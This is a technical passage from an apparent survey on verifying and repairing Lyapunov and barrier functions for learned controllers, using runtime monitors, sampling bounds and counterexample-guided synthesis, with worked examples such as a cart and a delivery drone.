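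For the cart with its valid V = 7 x1² + 2 x1 x2 + 3 x2² on the disc |x| ≤ 1, S and L are both 2.29 and M and K are both 14.5, which gives ε ≈ 76Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.76. The true V' is −4|x|², whose magnitude is below 0.76 at every state within 0.44 of the equilibrium, so the bound can't settle the sign of V' there. Reading ten times as often cuts ε to 0.076, but the uncertain zone only shrinks to a radius of 0.14. Any fixed error bound leaves such a zone, because V' goes to zero at the equilibrium.

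Some of this uncertainty comes from using the same constants everywhere. Near the target the cart is slower and V is flatter, so on a disc of radius r around the target the bound becomes 76Δr², which shrinks as fast as V' does. With Δ = 0.01, the bound is about a fifth of V' at the edge of the disc, however small the disc is.

If the readings are exact, a positive estimate proves that V rose at some moment between them, since the average of V' between them cannot be positive if V' was negative throughout. The monitor may still flag the wrong state, because V could have been falling at x and risen a little later. It can also miss a short rise if a larger fall offsets it before the next reading.

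### Noise and model error

Sensor noise can make V appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose each reading of the cart's state is off by up to e. At distance r from the target, this changes V by up to about 14.5re per reading. The estimate of V' can therefore be off by up to about 29re/Δ. The true value is −4r², so false alarms are possible within roughly 7.2e/Δ of the target.

With e = 0.001, the zone of possible false alarms has a radius of about 0.07 when readings are 0.1 time units apart and about 0.7 when they are 0.01 apart. More frequent readings reduce the error from averaging but amplify the effect of noise. A monitor can compensate by comparing readings further apart, or by raising an alarm only when the estimate exceeds the largest error that noise could cause.

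Model error can make V actually rise on the machine even though V is valid for the model. On the sloping track mentioned earlier, a constant force of 0.1 moves a cart released at the origin until it comes to rest at x1 = 0.05, so V starts at 0 and ends at 0.0175. Model error can be detected by computing V' from the model at the state where V rose. If V' is clearly negative there and the logged rise is too large to be noise, the model is wrong. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system is still hard to quantify.

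### How much rising is tolerable

A weaker condition can allow for rises that do no harm. Samari and colleagues describe *k-inductive* barrier functions, which may move the wrong way by a limited amount in up to k − 1 single steps, provided they don't do so over any k steps taken together. The same idea works for the cart's V = x1² + x2². Each swing lasts 2.37 time units and multiplies the state by −0.305, so V falls by 91% over a swing from any starting state. V' never exceeds 0.42V, which limits how far V can rise in between. Comparing V once per swing therefore proves convergence, even though V' is positive in a quarter of the plane.

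Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, allow V to rise in small patches of the state space. They consider the shell where V lies between two levels c1 and c2. Call a state bad if V' ≥ −aV there, for a chosen rate a > 0, so that V rises or falls too slowly. Their theorem has three main requirements:

- the shell contains no equilibrium,
- V' is below ac1 everywhere in the shell,
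- every connected patch of bad states has a volume of at most ε, where ε is below a threshold that depends on V and the dynamics.

Then any trajectory that starts below level c2 − δ stays below c2, and after a finite time it remains below c1 + δ. Here δ = hε^(1/n) + gε, where n is the number of state variables and h and g are constants. The theorem limits the size of each patch but not the number of patches.

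The proof relies on V' changing gradually from state to state. If V' is clearly too high at one state, it is also too high in a small ball around that state. As the trajectory crosses a patch, this ball sweeps out a tube that lies entirely inside the patch. The state moves at some minimum speed because the shell has no equilibrium, and its path cannot bend sharply enough for the tube to overlap itself. The trajectory can therefore spend only a short time crossing a small patch. V is falling when the trajectory enters and leaves the patch, and the time in between is too short for a net rise in V.

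The theorem would be false without the first requirement, because the state could stop at an equilibrium inside even an arbitrarily small patch.

Liu and colleagues give an example in the plane with V = |x|². The state spirals towards the origin with V' = −2V, except in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0), where the inward motion weakens and, within about 0.0001 of the centre, reverses. The disc's area is 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the threshold of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the shell where |x| lies between 0.7 and 1. The theorem therefore applies, and trajectories that start just inside |x| = 1 end up within 0.7044 of the origin. There are no bad states closer in, so these trajectories continue to the origin.

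The threshold here is only 0.024% of the shell's area, and Liu and colleagues call it rather conservative. It shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows, because it is proportional to the cross-section of the tube. With this example's radius of 0.0021, the cross-section is 0.004 in the plane and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in six dimensions. When bad patches occur at every level, Liu and colleagues' proof of convergence to the origin requires the patches to become smaller towards the origin.

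Chang and Gao apply the theorem to learned controllers with unknown dynamics. They divide the state space into cells, estimate V' at the centre of each, and plot the cells that fail. They judge from the plots that the patches of failing cells are small enough, but they give no value for the size threshold. One of their systems is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Ten cells per axis would mean 10¹² cells, so the check can hardly have covered the whole region.

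### What many samples can establish

Statistical methods bound how often or how badly a certificate fails. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) give an early analysis of this kind in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*. They draw n starting states at random, record the trajectories, and look for a V with k adjustable parameters that meets the decrease condition with a margin along all of them. If they find one, with high confidence the probability that V breaks the condition on a new trajectory is at most k/n, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

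One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that recovers from random pushes. The Lyapunov function V was trained on 50,000 runs and tested on 10,000 more. A run counted as a failure if V violated the decrease condition at any of 199 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11% at 99% confidence. The robot may well have recovered in many of the runs that counted as failures.

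If all the certificate's conditions hold along a trajectory, that trajectory has the property. Rickard and colleagues' bound on the rate of certificate violations is therefore also a bound on the rate of property violations. The bound is lower when fewer of the training trajectories are enough to reproduce the same certificate. It covers properties with a deadline, such as reaching a goal set within T steps, but not convergence.

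As with plain test runs, the starting states must be drawn independently from the distribution that applies in use, so a thousand readings from one run count as one sample. Even when the failure rate is low, there may be a set of starting states from which V always fails. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns certificates for systems with random disturbances, acknowledges this limitation of its statistical method, but the number of samples the method needs does not depend on the number of state variables.

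Boffi and colleagues derive a guarantee without probabilities by assuming that trajectories that start close together stay close together. This assumption is stronger than ordinary stability, so using the method means assuming much of what an engineer would want to prove. If only a small fraction of starting states lead to trajectories along which V does not fall clearly, then every starting state away from the edge of the starting set has a neighbor from which V does fall clearly. The two trajectories stay close, so V falls along both. Near the origin, V falls too slowly for this argument to work, so a ball there remains uncertified. Halving the ball's radius takes 16 times as many trajectories with two state variables and about 17 million times as many with 12.

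*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates the largest value of V' in a shell around the target instead of a failure rate. The method samples states rather than runs, and needs the equations of the dynamics. It runs many random searches that move towards higher values of V', groups the results, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to the highest value from each group. It accepts the shell if an upper confidence bound on that end is negative. A separate proof has to cover the states that the shell encloses.

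On a standard test system with two state variables, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the true region of attraction, and SCORE certified 83% using the same V. SCORE's confidence level holds only if the searches have explored the shell thoroughly, which a finite number of steps cannot guarantee. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

The example of Liu and colleagues shows how such a search could miss positive values of V'. Outside the small disc, V' = −2|x|², so the searches move towards the inner edge of the shell, where V' is −0.98. They find the positive values only if one of them starts in or enters the disc, which fills 0.02% of the shell. If none does, the estimated maximum will be close to −0.98 and the program will probably accept the shell. That would do no harm in this example, but it would if the disc contained an equilibrium.

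SCORE's largest test had 500 state variables and finished within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence level of 99.99%. The system was linear, so its stability could have been determined exactly from its eigenvalues. The test shows that the method is fast at that size, but it is weak evidence that the method would find a narrow violation in a nonlinear loop.

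## Repairing a Lyapunov function from counterexamples

The cart converges from every start, so when V = x1² + x2² rises at (1, −0.5), we need to change V but can keep the controller.

### Repairing the cart's V by hand

We keep V quadratic but leave its coefficients open:

V = a x1² + 2b x1 x2 + c x2².

Along the closed loop, its rate of change is

V' = −4b x1² + 2(a − b − 2c) x1 x2 − 2(c − b) x2².

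At (1, −0.5) this equals 1.5c − a − 2.5b, so V falls there if and only if a + 2.5b > 1.5c. The failed candidate, with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, violates this condition because 1 < 1.5.

Raising a to 2 satisfies the inequality. The new candidate is 2x1² + x2², which is twice the cart's energy, and V' = −2x2². But V' is zero at (1, 0), where the cart is momentarily at rest, so this state is another counterexample. In terms of b, V' at this state is −4b, so b must be positive.

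Many coefficients meet both inequalities, and some of them still fail elsewhere. With a = 4, b = 0.1 and c = 1, for example, V rises at (1, 0.5). A safer way is to choose V' first. If we ask for V' = −(x1² + x2²), matching coefficients gives 4b = 1, 2(c − b) = 1 and a = b + 2c. The solution is a = 1.75, b = 0.25 and c = 0.75, or

V = 1.75 x1² + 0.5 x1 x2 + 0.75 x2².

This V is positive away from the origin because ac > b², and it falls at every state except the origin. It is a quarter of 7x1² + 2x1x2 + 3x2², the valid function from earlier.

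Multiplying V by a positive constant affects neither condition, so we can set c = 1 and draw all the choices in the plane of a and b. V' is negative away from the origin exactly when

(a − b − 2)² + 8(b − ½)² < 2,

which is the inside of an ellipse. The candidate x1² + x2² is the point (1, 0), outside the ellipse. The candidate 2x1² + x2² is (2, 0), exactly on its edge, and the repaired V is (2.33, 0.33), well inside.

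### Automating the repair

A computer can make such repairs in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A program called the learner fits a candidate to a stored set of states, and a verifier then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If the verifier proves there is none, the loop ends with a valid V. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the stored set and the learner fits a new candidate. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used this loop in 2006 to fill in missing parts of computer programs.

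Control engineers arrived at the counterexample loop through simulation. In 2008, Topcu, Packard and Seiler used simulated trajectories to narrow down the coefficients of a polynomial V, then checked the candidates with sum-of-squares programming. Kapinski and colleagues (2014) also fitted V to simulations, and used a solver's counterexamples to improve it. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) applied the loop to neural networks, with dReal as the verifier.

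That method leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and dReal can return false counterexamples. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems for polynomial dynamics with a fixed controller. Its networks square each neuron's input, so V is also a polynomial, and the solver Z3 can decide exactly whether a polynomial formula has a solution.

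One of their test systems is x1' = −x1 + x1x2, x2' = −x2, which Yarbrough and colleagues also used. On a disc of radius 100, the loop found a valid V after two counterexamples. In tests on four systems, restricted to states with no negative coordinates, it succeeded at radii from 100 to 1,000 and took 0.3 to 33 seconds, while *Neural Lyapunov Control* timed out beyond radius 1.

V falls throughout discs of these radii, but it proves convergence only from sublevel sets that fit inside them. On the disc of radius 100, V was a quadratic αx1² + 2βx1x2 + γx2². At x2 = 2 its rate of change is 2αx1² − 8γ. For this to be negative out to the edge of the disc, α can be at most about 0.0004γ, so V rises very slowly along the x1 axis. Any sublevel set that fits inside the disc therefore crosses the x2 axis no further out than about 2. This V thus proves convergence only from a thin slice of the disc,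 although the system converges from all of it.

### When the loop is sure to stop

At any fixed state, the cart's V and V' are linear in a, b and c. A counterexample therefore rules out the half of the coefficient space that lies on the failed candidate's side of a flat boundary. With c = 1, the counterexample (1, −0.5) rules out everything on or below the line a + 2.5b = 1.5, and (1, 0) rules out everything on or below b = 0. Both lines just touch the ellipse of valid choices. Every other state gives a line like this, and the ellipse is the region that no state rules out.

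The learner must then find a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming does quickly. If no such point exists, no V of the chosen form is valid.

The loop can still run forever if the learner picks candidates badly. Suppose a and b start between −5 and 5 and the learner always picks the largest a that the cuts allow. The remaining set always contains the whole ellipse, so its largest a is at least as large as any in the ellipse. The candidate is therefore never inside the ellipse, and the verifier always finds another counterexample.

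In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) learned functions made of a fixed number of flat pieces. Their basic loop may never end, so they modified it using an argument from *cutting-plane methods*, which pick each candidate near the middle of the set of remaining candidates so that every cut removes a large part of the set.

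Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Each cut then reduces the volume of the largest ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of what it was. If there are r coefficients, each between −Δ and Δ, the largest ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ after at most

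r ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

rounds. The loop can stop there, because any valid choice that remains would fail if its coefficients changed by as little as δ. For a quadratic V with four state variables, r is 10, and with Δ/δ = 1,000 the limit is 586 rounds.

For the cart we can get a tighter bound, because we know how large the set of valid choices is. The largest ellipse in the starting square is a disc with area 25π, and the ellipse of valid choices has area 0.71π. Since (8/9)³¹ × 25 is less than 0.71, the learner must find a valid V after at most 30 counterexamples.

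Other methods use the *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of its margins in all the inequalities. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) and *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) apply it to systems that switch between different dynamics. Hsieh and colleagues use it in their method for unknown dynamics. None of their successful runs took more than seven rounds. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the learner found a valid quadratic V in the first round from 16 samples, and the method used the rest of its 488 samples to prove that this V was valid.

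### What changes when V is a neural network

V is linear in the weights of a network's last layer but not in the others. One of the networks that Abate and colleagues use is

V = (w1x1 + w2x2)² + (w3x1 + w4x2)².

Reversing the sign of every weight leaves V unchanged, so if one set of weights is valid, the opposite set is too. Their average has every weight at zero, which gives V = 0. No flat boundary can separate these failed weights from all the valid ones, because they are the midpoint of two valid sets.

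The proof of termination no longer applies, and the learner can't prove that no valid V exists. If training fails to find a V that meets the conditions at the stored states, the cause may be a poor starting point or too few training steps. Abate and colleagues say that their loop may never end, and they stop it after 100 rounds.

How well the repair works in practice depends a lot on which states the learner gets. Abate and colleagues warn that if each round adds only one or two counterexamples, the network may adjust to just those states, and the next counterexamples will be right beside them. They therefore add 20 random points from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. Yarbrough and colleagues' piece-by-piece check also gives the learner a more varied set of states.

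Another option is to move from the counterexample to the worst violation nearby, as Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) do in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* by taking gradient steps that increase the violation. Suppose a verifier rejects the cart's V = x1² + x2² with the counterexample (1, −0.1), where V' = 0.18. The resulting cut is a + 18.9b > 1.9. Its boundary is only 0.05 from the failed candidate in the plane of a and b, so an almost identical candidate could satisfy it. At the same distance from the origin, V rises fastest at (0.93, −0.38), where V' = 0.42. The cut from that state is a + 3.4b > 1.6. Its boundary is 0.16 from the failed candidate, so it forces a larger change.

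The learner also has to keep the old counterexamples. If it trained the cart's V only on (1, 0), the only requirement would be b > 0. The choice a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1 would meet it, but V would again rise at (1, −0.5), at a rate of 0.25.

A margin also restores a weak form of the termination guarantee. Suppose training achieves V' ≤ −m at every stored state, and no candidate's V' changes by more than G per unit of distance. Then V' is negative everywhere within m/G of a stored state, so the next counterexample must be at least that far from all the previous ones. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such states, so the loop must stop. The argument applies to neural networks if their weights stay bounded and training always reaches the margin. But with m/G = 0.01, the upper bound is about 13,000 counterexamples in a unit square and about 10¹³ in a six-dimensional unit cube.

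A fixed margin is impossible near the equilibrium, where V' goes to zero. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) uses a margin in every loss term and leaves a small ball around the equilibrium unverified. It concludes that trajectories enter this ball and stay there, which is too strong because, as explained earlier, a trajectory can leave such a ball after entering it.

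Huang and colleagues study systems that switch between several modes, each with its own Lyapunov function V, and the value must drop at every switch. If the system can switch from mode 1 to mode 2 and back at the same state, V1 has to be both larger and smaller than V2 there. These conditions contradict each other, so no amount of training can satisfy them, though Huang and colleagues describe the problem with unrestricted switching as conflicting gradients. They avoid it by allowing each switch only in its own part of the state space.

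### Repair from monitored runs

If the dynamics are unknown, a verifier may have nothing to work with. Yu and colleagues put a runtime monitor in its place. The appendix of their paper gives the algorithm for Lyapunov functions:

1. Build the monitor, start with an empty set of new training data, and draw D starting states at random.
2. Run the system from each of these states and record its state at a fixed list of times.
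3. Give each recorded state to the monitor, and add the state to the new data if the monitor raises an alarm.
4. Split the new data into states inside the goal set and states outside it.
5. Retrain on these data. To repair the controller as well, train both networks. To repair only the certificate, freeze the controller and train V.

For states in the goal set, the loss is the average of V². For other states, it penalises positive estimates of V' and negative values of V. Yu and colleagues describe monitoring and retraining as a loop that ends when the monitor finds no more violations, but the algorithm they list makes a single pass.

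Even if the alarms stop, V may still be invalid, because the monitor checks only the states that the system visits. Retraining also uses only the new violations, so V can start to decrease at those states but stop decreasing at others, as the cart example showed. Adding the flagged states to the original training data would be an easy way to reduce this risk.

The monitor also raises no alarm if V is exactly zero outside the goal set, because it checks whether V is falling there only where V is positive. V = 0 everywhere would therefore pass the monitor as written, and it would also bring the loss to zero. Raising an alarm whenever V ≤ 0 outside the goal set would fix the monitor, and a positive lower bound on V, like the one described earlier for training, would fix the loss.

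Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables. They monitored 25,000 runs, collected 3,000 violations, and retrained V and the controller together. The decrease condition held 83.13% of the time before the repair and 91.32% afterwards, so the share of time in violation fell by about half.

The count of 3,000 seems inconsistent with these rates. Each drone run has 1,200 recorded states, for a total of 30 million across all runs, so a violation rate of 17% would mean about five million violations. The 3,000 may be the number of states kept for training.

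The result is encouraging, but the condition still fails almost 9% of the time, so it doesn't show that V became a valid certificate. There is no baseline, such as the same amount of extra training on random states, so we can't tell how much the monitor contributed. The drone is also the only system on which they repaired a Lyapunov function. In another drone experiment, they used a Lyapunov function and a barrier function together to repair the controller. Over 50 runs, the repaired controller was safer and reached its target in fewer steps on average, but the test doesn't separate the effects of the two functions.

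Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired controller could in principle be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that already work well, such as those that are safe at least 90% of the time.

### Repair by summing

Sometimes we can build a valid certificate from the failed one without training. The cart's V = x1² + x2² rises for part of every swing, but it is always lower at the end of any period of at least one time unit than at the start. If we read the state every 0.25 time units, starting from (1, −0.5), the first five values of V are 1.25, 1.33, 1.26, 1.04 and 0.75. V rises at the first step, but after four steps, or one time unit, it is below its starting value.

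The sum of four consecutive values falls from 1.25 + 1.33 + 1.26 + 1.04 = 4.88 to 1.33 + 1.26 + 1.04 + 0.75 = 4.38. The two sums share three values, so the sum falls because 0.75 replaces the larger 1.25.

The same thing works whenever V falls over every m steps, meaning that V(x_{k+m}) < V(x_k) for every x_k other than the equilibrium. Define

W(x_k) = V(x_k) + V(x_{k+1}) + … + V(x_{k+m−1}).

One step later, the sum has lost its first term and gained a new last one, so

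W(x_{k+1}) − W(x_k) = V(x_{k+m}) − V(x_k) < 0.

W is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and continuous if V and the closed loop are. It is therefore an ordinary Lyapunov function that falls at every step. If W ≤ c at some state, then V ≤ c at that state and at the next m − 1 states, so a sublevel set of W also limits how far V can rise over those steps. However, computing W requires a model that can predict m − 1 steps ahead, and a verifier has to follow the closed loop through all m steps.

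In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral. For the cart's x1² + x2², integrating over the whole future trajectory gives Massera's formula with α(r) = r²:

W(x) = ∫₀^∞ |φ(t, x)|² dt.

This W and the repaired V = 1.75x1² + 0.5x1x2 + 0.75x2² both fall at the rate |x|² and approach zero as the cart converges, so they must be equal everywhere.

Here, integrating over one swing gives the same V as integrating over the whole future, apart from a constant factor. Each swing multiplies the state by −0.305, so the integral over one swing is 1 − 0.305² = 0.907 times the integral over all of them.

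### Starting from a value function

Reinforcement learning often produces something close to this integral. Many methods train a *value function* J alongside the controller, which estimates the total future cost or reward from each state. With costs, and with ℓ(x) as the cost of the current step, it satisfies

J(x) = ℓ(x) + γ J(next state).

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. Without discounting, J would fall by ℓ(x) at every step and would be a natural Lyapunov function. Discounting can make J rise instead. For example, if γ = 0.99, J(x) = 50 and ℓ(x) = 0.3, the next value of J is 49.7/0.99, or about 50.2.

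Long and colleagues repair J in two ways. They add a trained correction, and they replace the one-step condition with a weighted average over the next M steps:

(1/M) [σ1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + σM V(x_{k+M})] < V(x_k).

The weights σi can't be negative and must average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values of V must be below V(x_k). Such a V is called a *generalized Lyapunov function*.

They illustrate the idea with the system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k and the cost x² + u². The controller that minimises the discounted cost stabilises the system whenever γ > 1/3. An existing one-step test certifies this only for γ > 0.81, and their two-step test for γ > 0.62. But V = x² decreases at every step whenever this closed loop is stable. The example therefore shows an improvement in a test that uses only limited information about the controller, not that one-step Lyapunov functions are too restrictive.

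In the harder experiments, Long and colleagues looked 15 steps ahead for a pendulum and 20 for a cart with a pole. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it upright directly, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all one million for the cart and pole. This evidence from samples puts the pendulum's failure rate below 0.023% at 90% confidence, if the test states were random and independent. Long and colleagues left out a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole.

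They did obtain formal proofs for smaller networks by training V and the controller together, keeping the weights σi fixed, and checking the result with α,β-CROWN. With three steps instead of one, the certified region for a pendulum more than doubled, from 42.9 to 89.6, but the regions for a path-tracking vehicle and a planar quadrotor grew by only about 10%. Verification also took longer, because α,β-CROWN had to bound every intermediate state.

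With fixed weights, we can turn a generalized Lyapunov function into an ordinary one by summing. Write wi = σi/M and define

W(x_k) = c0 V(x_k) + c1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + c_{M−1} V(x_{k+M−1}),

where ci is the sum of all the weights after wi, so that c0 = w1 + … + wM and c_{M−1} = wM. Subtracting W(x_k) from W(x_{k+1}) leaves

w1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + wM V(x_{k+M}) − c0 V(x_k).

Since c0 is at least 1, the averaged condition makes this negative. If only the last weight is nonzero and σM = M, every ci is 1 and we get the plain sum again.

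Long and colleagues propose a different formula, with coefficients 1, β, β² and so on, but it can fail. For example, with two equally weighted steps, V can go from 1 to 1.99 and then to 0.005. The average of the last two values is 0.9975, so the condition holds. Their formula allows β = 0.49, but the weighted sum of the current and next values then rises from 1.975 to 1.992. With the coefficients above, 1 and 0.5, it falls from 1.995 to 1.9925. Their main stability theorem doesn't rely on this formula, so the mistake affects only this construction.

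### Which repair to try first

Changing V alone is a sensible first step because it leaves the machine's behavior unchanged. Past test runs therefore remain valid, as do other certificates for the same controller, such as a barrier function. For the cart, changing V is enough.

If no new V passes, the next option is to claim a smaller sublevel set, provided that V does not rise at points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. The level must be below the value of V at every violation, not only at the ones found so far. In the scalar system x' = −x + x³ with V = x², a logged rise at x = 1.2 shows only that the level must be below 1.44, but the correct limit is 1. A program can find the limit by raising or lowering the level and running the verifier each time.

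Lowering the level can greatly shrink the certified region in high dimensions. If V is quadratic, halving the level divides the region's volume by 2 with two state variables, by 8 with six, and by 64 with 12.

The controller has to change if the system must be able to start from states that do not converge under it, such as x = 1.2 in the scalar system. Training the controller and V together can solve this, but V' then contains products of V's coefficients and the controller's gains. A counterexample therefore no longer makes a flat cut, even if V is quadratic.

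Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan recover the flat cuts with a *demonstrator*, an existing controller that the program can query for an input at any state. At each state, a control Lyapunov function needs only one input that makes it decrease, and different functions may need different inputs. The demonstrator fixes the input at each counterexample, so the decrease condition there becomes a single linear inequality in the coefficients of V. The loop may therefore miss functions that need other inputs. A bad demonstrator can make the search fail, but it can't make the loop accept a wrong certificate, because the verifier checks V independently.

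In one example, the demonstrator was a slow controller that plans 30 steps ahead. It steadied a cart on a spring by turning a weighted arm inside the cart. It appeared to work in hundreds of simulations, but there was no proof. The loop found a quadratic V with ten coefficients for a polynomial approximation of the dynamics. A simple formula based on V then replaced the slow planner, with a stability guarantee for the approximate model.

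Hsieh and colleagues suspect that a counterexample-guided search for a controller would tend to find one that is barely stable, since the loop stops as soon as the verifier finds no more counterexamples. Requiring a decay rate, V' ≤ −κV, helps prevent this.

After any change to V or the controller, the verifier has to check the whole region again. The cart's candidate with a = 4, b = 0.1 and c = 1 fixes both known counterexamples, yet V now rises at (1, 0.5), where x1² + x2² was falling at a rate of 1.5. The sublevel sets have also changed shape, so the certified level needs recalculating. If the repair only lowers the level, V and the closed loop stay the same, so every box that has already passed remains verified. The verifier only has to show that the smaller set avoids the boxes that failed.

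## Barrier functions and their repair

The cart's run from x1 = 1 converges but would hit a wall at x1 = −0.2. A barrier function B can prove that runs from a given set of starting states never reach the wall.

### The three conditions

Yu and colleagues use these conditions, where B' = ∇B · F is the rate at which B changes along the closed loop:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
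- B'(x) + B(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

The third condition lets B fall, but too slowly to reach zero. To prove this, take a trajectory that starts with B > 0 and suppose B first reaches 0 at time t1. The third condition holds until then, so e^t B has the derivative e^t (B' + B) ≥ 0 and cannot fall. At t1, e^t B is therefore at least as large as the starting value of B, which is positive, so B cannot be 0 there. B therefore stays positive, and by the second condition the trajectory never meets an unsafe state.

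The proof does not cover trajectories that start where B is exactly 0, although the first condition permits them. Suppose x' = 1, the only starting state is 0, and every state from 1 upwards is unsafe. B = −x² meets all three conditions, since B and B' are both zero at x = 0, yet the state reaches 1 after one time unit. We can rule out such cases by requiring B > 0 at the starting states. We can instead require the slope of B to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary B = 0. Trajectories then stay in the set where B ≥ 0, by a theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942, provided that the closed loop is Lipschitz.

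A Lyapunov function can supply a barrier function. The cart's V = 7x1² + 2x1x2 + 3x2² is at least 0.266 everywhere at or beyond the wall, so B = 0.26 − V is negative there, and B' = 4|x|² is never negative. This proves the cart safe when released at rest from x1 = 0.19. It is actually safe from as far away as 0.65, because it overshoots by only 31%. Another B could therefore cover more starting states.

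A car approaching a parked truck shows how the third condition limits a controller. Let d be the gap and v the closing speed, and let the car brake or accelerate at a rate of at most 1. The car needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so we use B = d − v²/2. If the car brakes at rate u, B' = −v + vu. At d = 10 and v = 4, B is 2, and the condition requires u ≥ 0.5. At the same gap with v = 2, every possible input meets the condition. Full braking always meets it, because it keeps B constant until the car stops.

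A function like B, for which some available input meets the third condition at every state where B ≥ 0, is called a *control barrier function*. It can be used in a *safety filter*, a program that checks each input from the controller and replaces any that violates the condition with the closest input that meets it.

### Safe systems without a barrier function

Every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function, but some safe systems have no barrier function. For example, suppose x' = −x starts at x = 1 and every state x ≤ 0 is unsafe. The system is safe because the state approaches 0 but never reaches it. A barrier function would have to be at or above 0 along the whole trajectory, which covers every x between 0 and 1. By continuity, it would also be at or above 0 at x = 0, but it has to be negative there because that state is unsafe.

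Converse theorems, which show that a safe system has a barrier function, need extra assumptions. An early one by Prajna and Rantzer assumes that some function strictly decreases along every trajectory in the region, which rules out regions that contain an equilibrium. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) recounts how later work relaxed such conditions, first for a class of structurally stable systems and then for *robustly* safe systems, which stay safe under any sufficiently small disturbance.

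Ratschan proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) that a barrier certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. The example above is not robustly safe, since any constant push to the left, however weak, takes the state past 0.

Another solution is to let B depend on time, which *On a Strong Robust-Safety Notion for Differential Inclusions* (2022) mentions as an option. In the example, B = x − e^(−t) works because it is 0 at the start and negative at every unsafe state, and B' + B = 0 throughout.

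Robust safety is sufficient for a barrier function to exist, but not necessary. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) gives an example, but a system that never moves is a simpler one. If x' = 0, the state starts at 1 and x ≤ 0 is unsafe, then B = x − 0.5 meets all three conditions, even though a weak constant push in the negative direction would eventually move the state into the unsafe set.

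### Repair from monitored runs

Yu and colleagues repair barrier functions with the loop of monitoring and retraining described in the previous section. The loss has one term per condition, each averaged over its own training set: max(0, −B) over starting states, max(0, B) over unsafe states, and max(0, −B' − B) over states where B ≥ 0, with B' estimated from two successive readings. As with V = 0, setting B = 0 everywhere brings the loss to zero, so adding a margin to the second term would be sensible.

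The monitor raises an alarm if the system enters an unsafe state, if B is negative at any recorded state, or if B ≥ 0 but the estimate of B' + B is negative. The algorithm then sorts the flagged states into the three training sets, but as written, it drops any state where B < 0 unless it is a starting state or an unsafe one.

A second monitor is meant to warn in advance. It estimates how soon the system could enter the unsafe set, how soon B could become negative, and how soon the third condition could fail. For each estimate, it searches for the accelerations, within a physical limit, that would cause the event soonest from the current position and velocity. The user sets a threshold for each time. According to the text, the monitor warns when an estimate is below its threshold, but the printed formula reverses the inequality.

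These estimates don't account for what the controller will do. The car at d = 10 and v = 4 could hit the truck in 2 time units by accelerating, so a threshold of 3 would trigger a warning even if the car were already braking hard enough to stop in time.

The main test used the simulated delivery drone from the previous section, which has to avoid 1,024 other drones. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the controller and B together, and averaged the results over 50 new runs. The baseline flags only collisions. The last row gives the results for the predictive monitor with the thresholds that flagged the most states.

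| | Flagged states | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time the third condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Collisions only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the certificate cut the time in the unsafe set from 6.0% to 0.9%, while monitoring collisions alone cut it to 3.4%. This is the best evidence in the paper that certificate violations are useful training data. The number of flagged states seems to matter little, since another setting of the predictive monitor flagged only 146 states and still reached 99.06%.

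The counts are puzzling because the certificate monitor also flags every collision, so it could not have flagged fewer states than the baseline on the same runs. They are also far too low for the violation rates, as in the Lyapunov experiment, and may be the numbers of states kept for training.

The repaired B is not a valid barrier function. The third condition still failed about 9% of the time. The drone also spent 0.87% of the time in the unsafe set, while B was at or above 0 essentially all of the time, so B must have been at or above 0 at some unsafe states, which violates the second condition. The controller improved a lot, but B does not prove that it is safe.

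In the other task, a ship with six state variables moves along a river among 32 other ships. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues froze it and retrained only B. They monitored 15,000 runs in a first round and 20,000 more in a second. Their plots of 50 test runs show far fewer violations of the second and third conditions after the repair, but the paper gives no overall violation rate. Yu and colleagues also report clear improvements from repairing only B for the drone.

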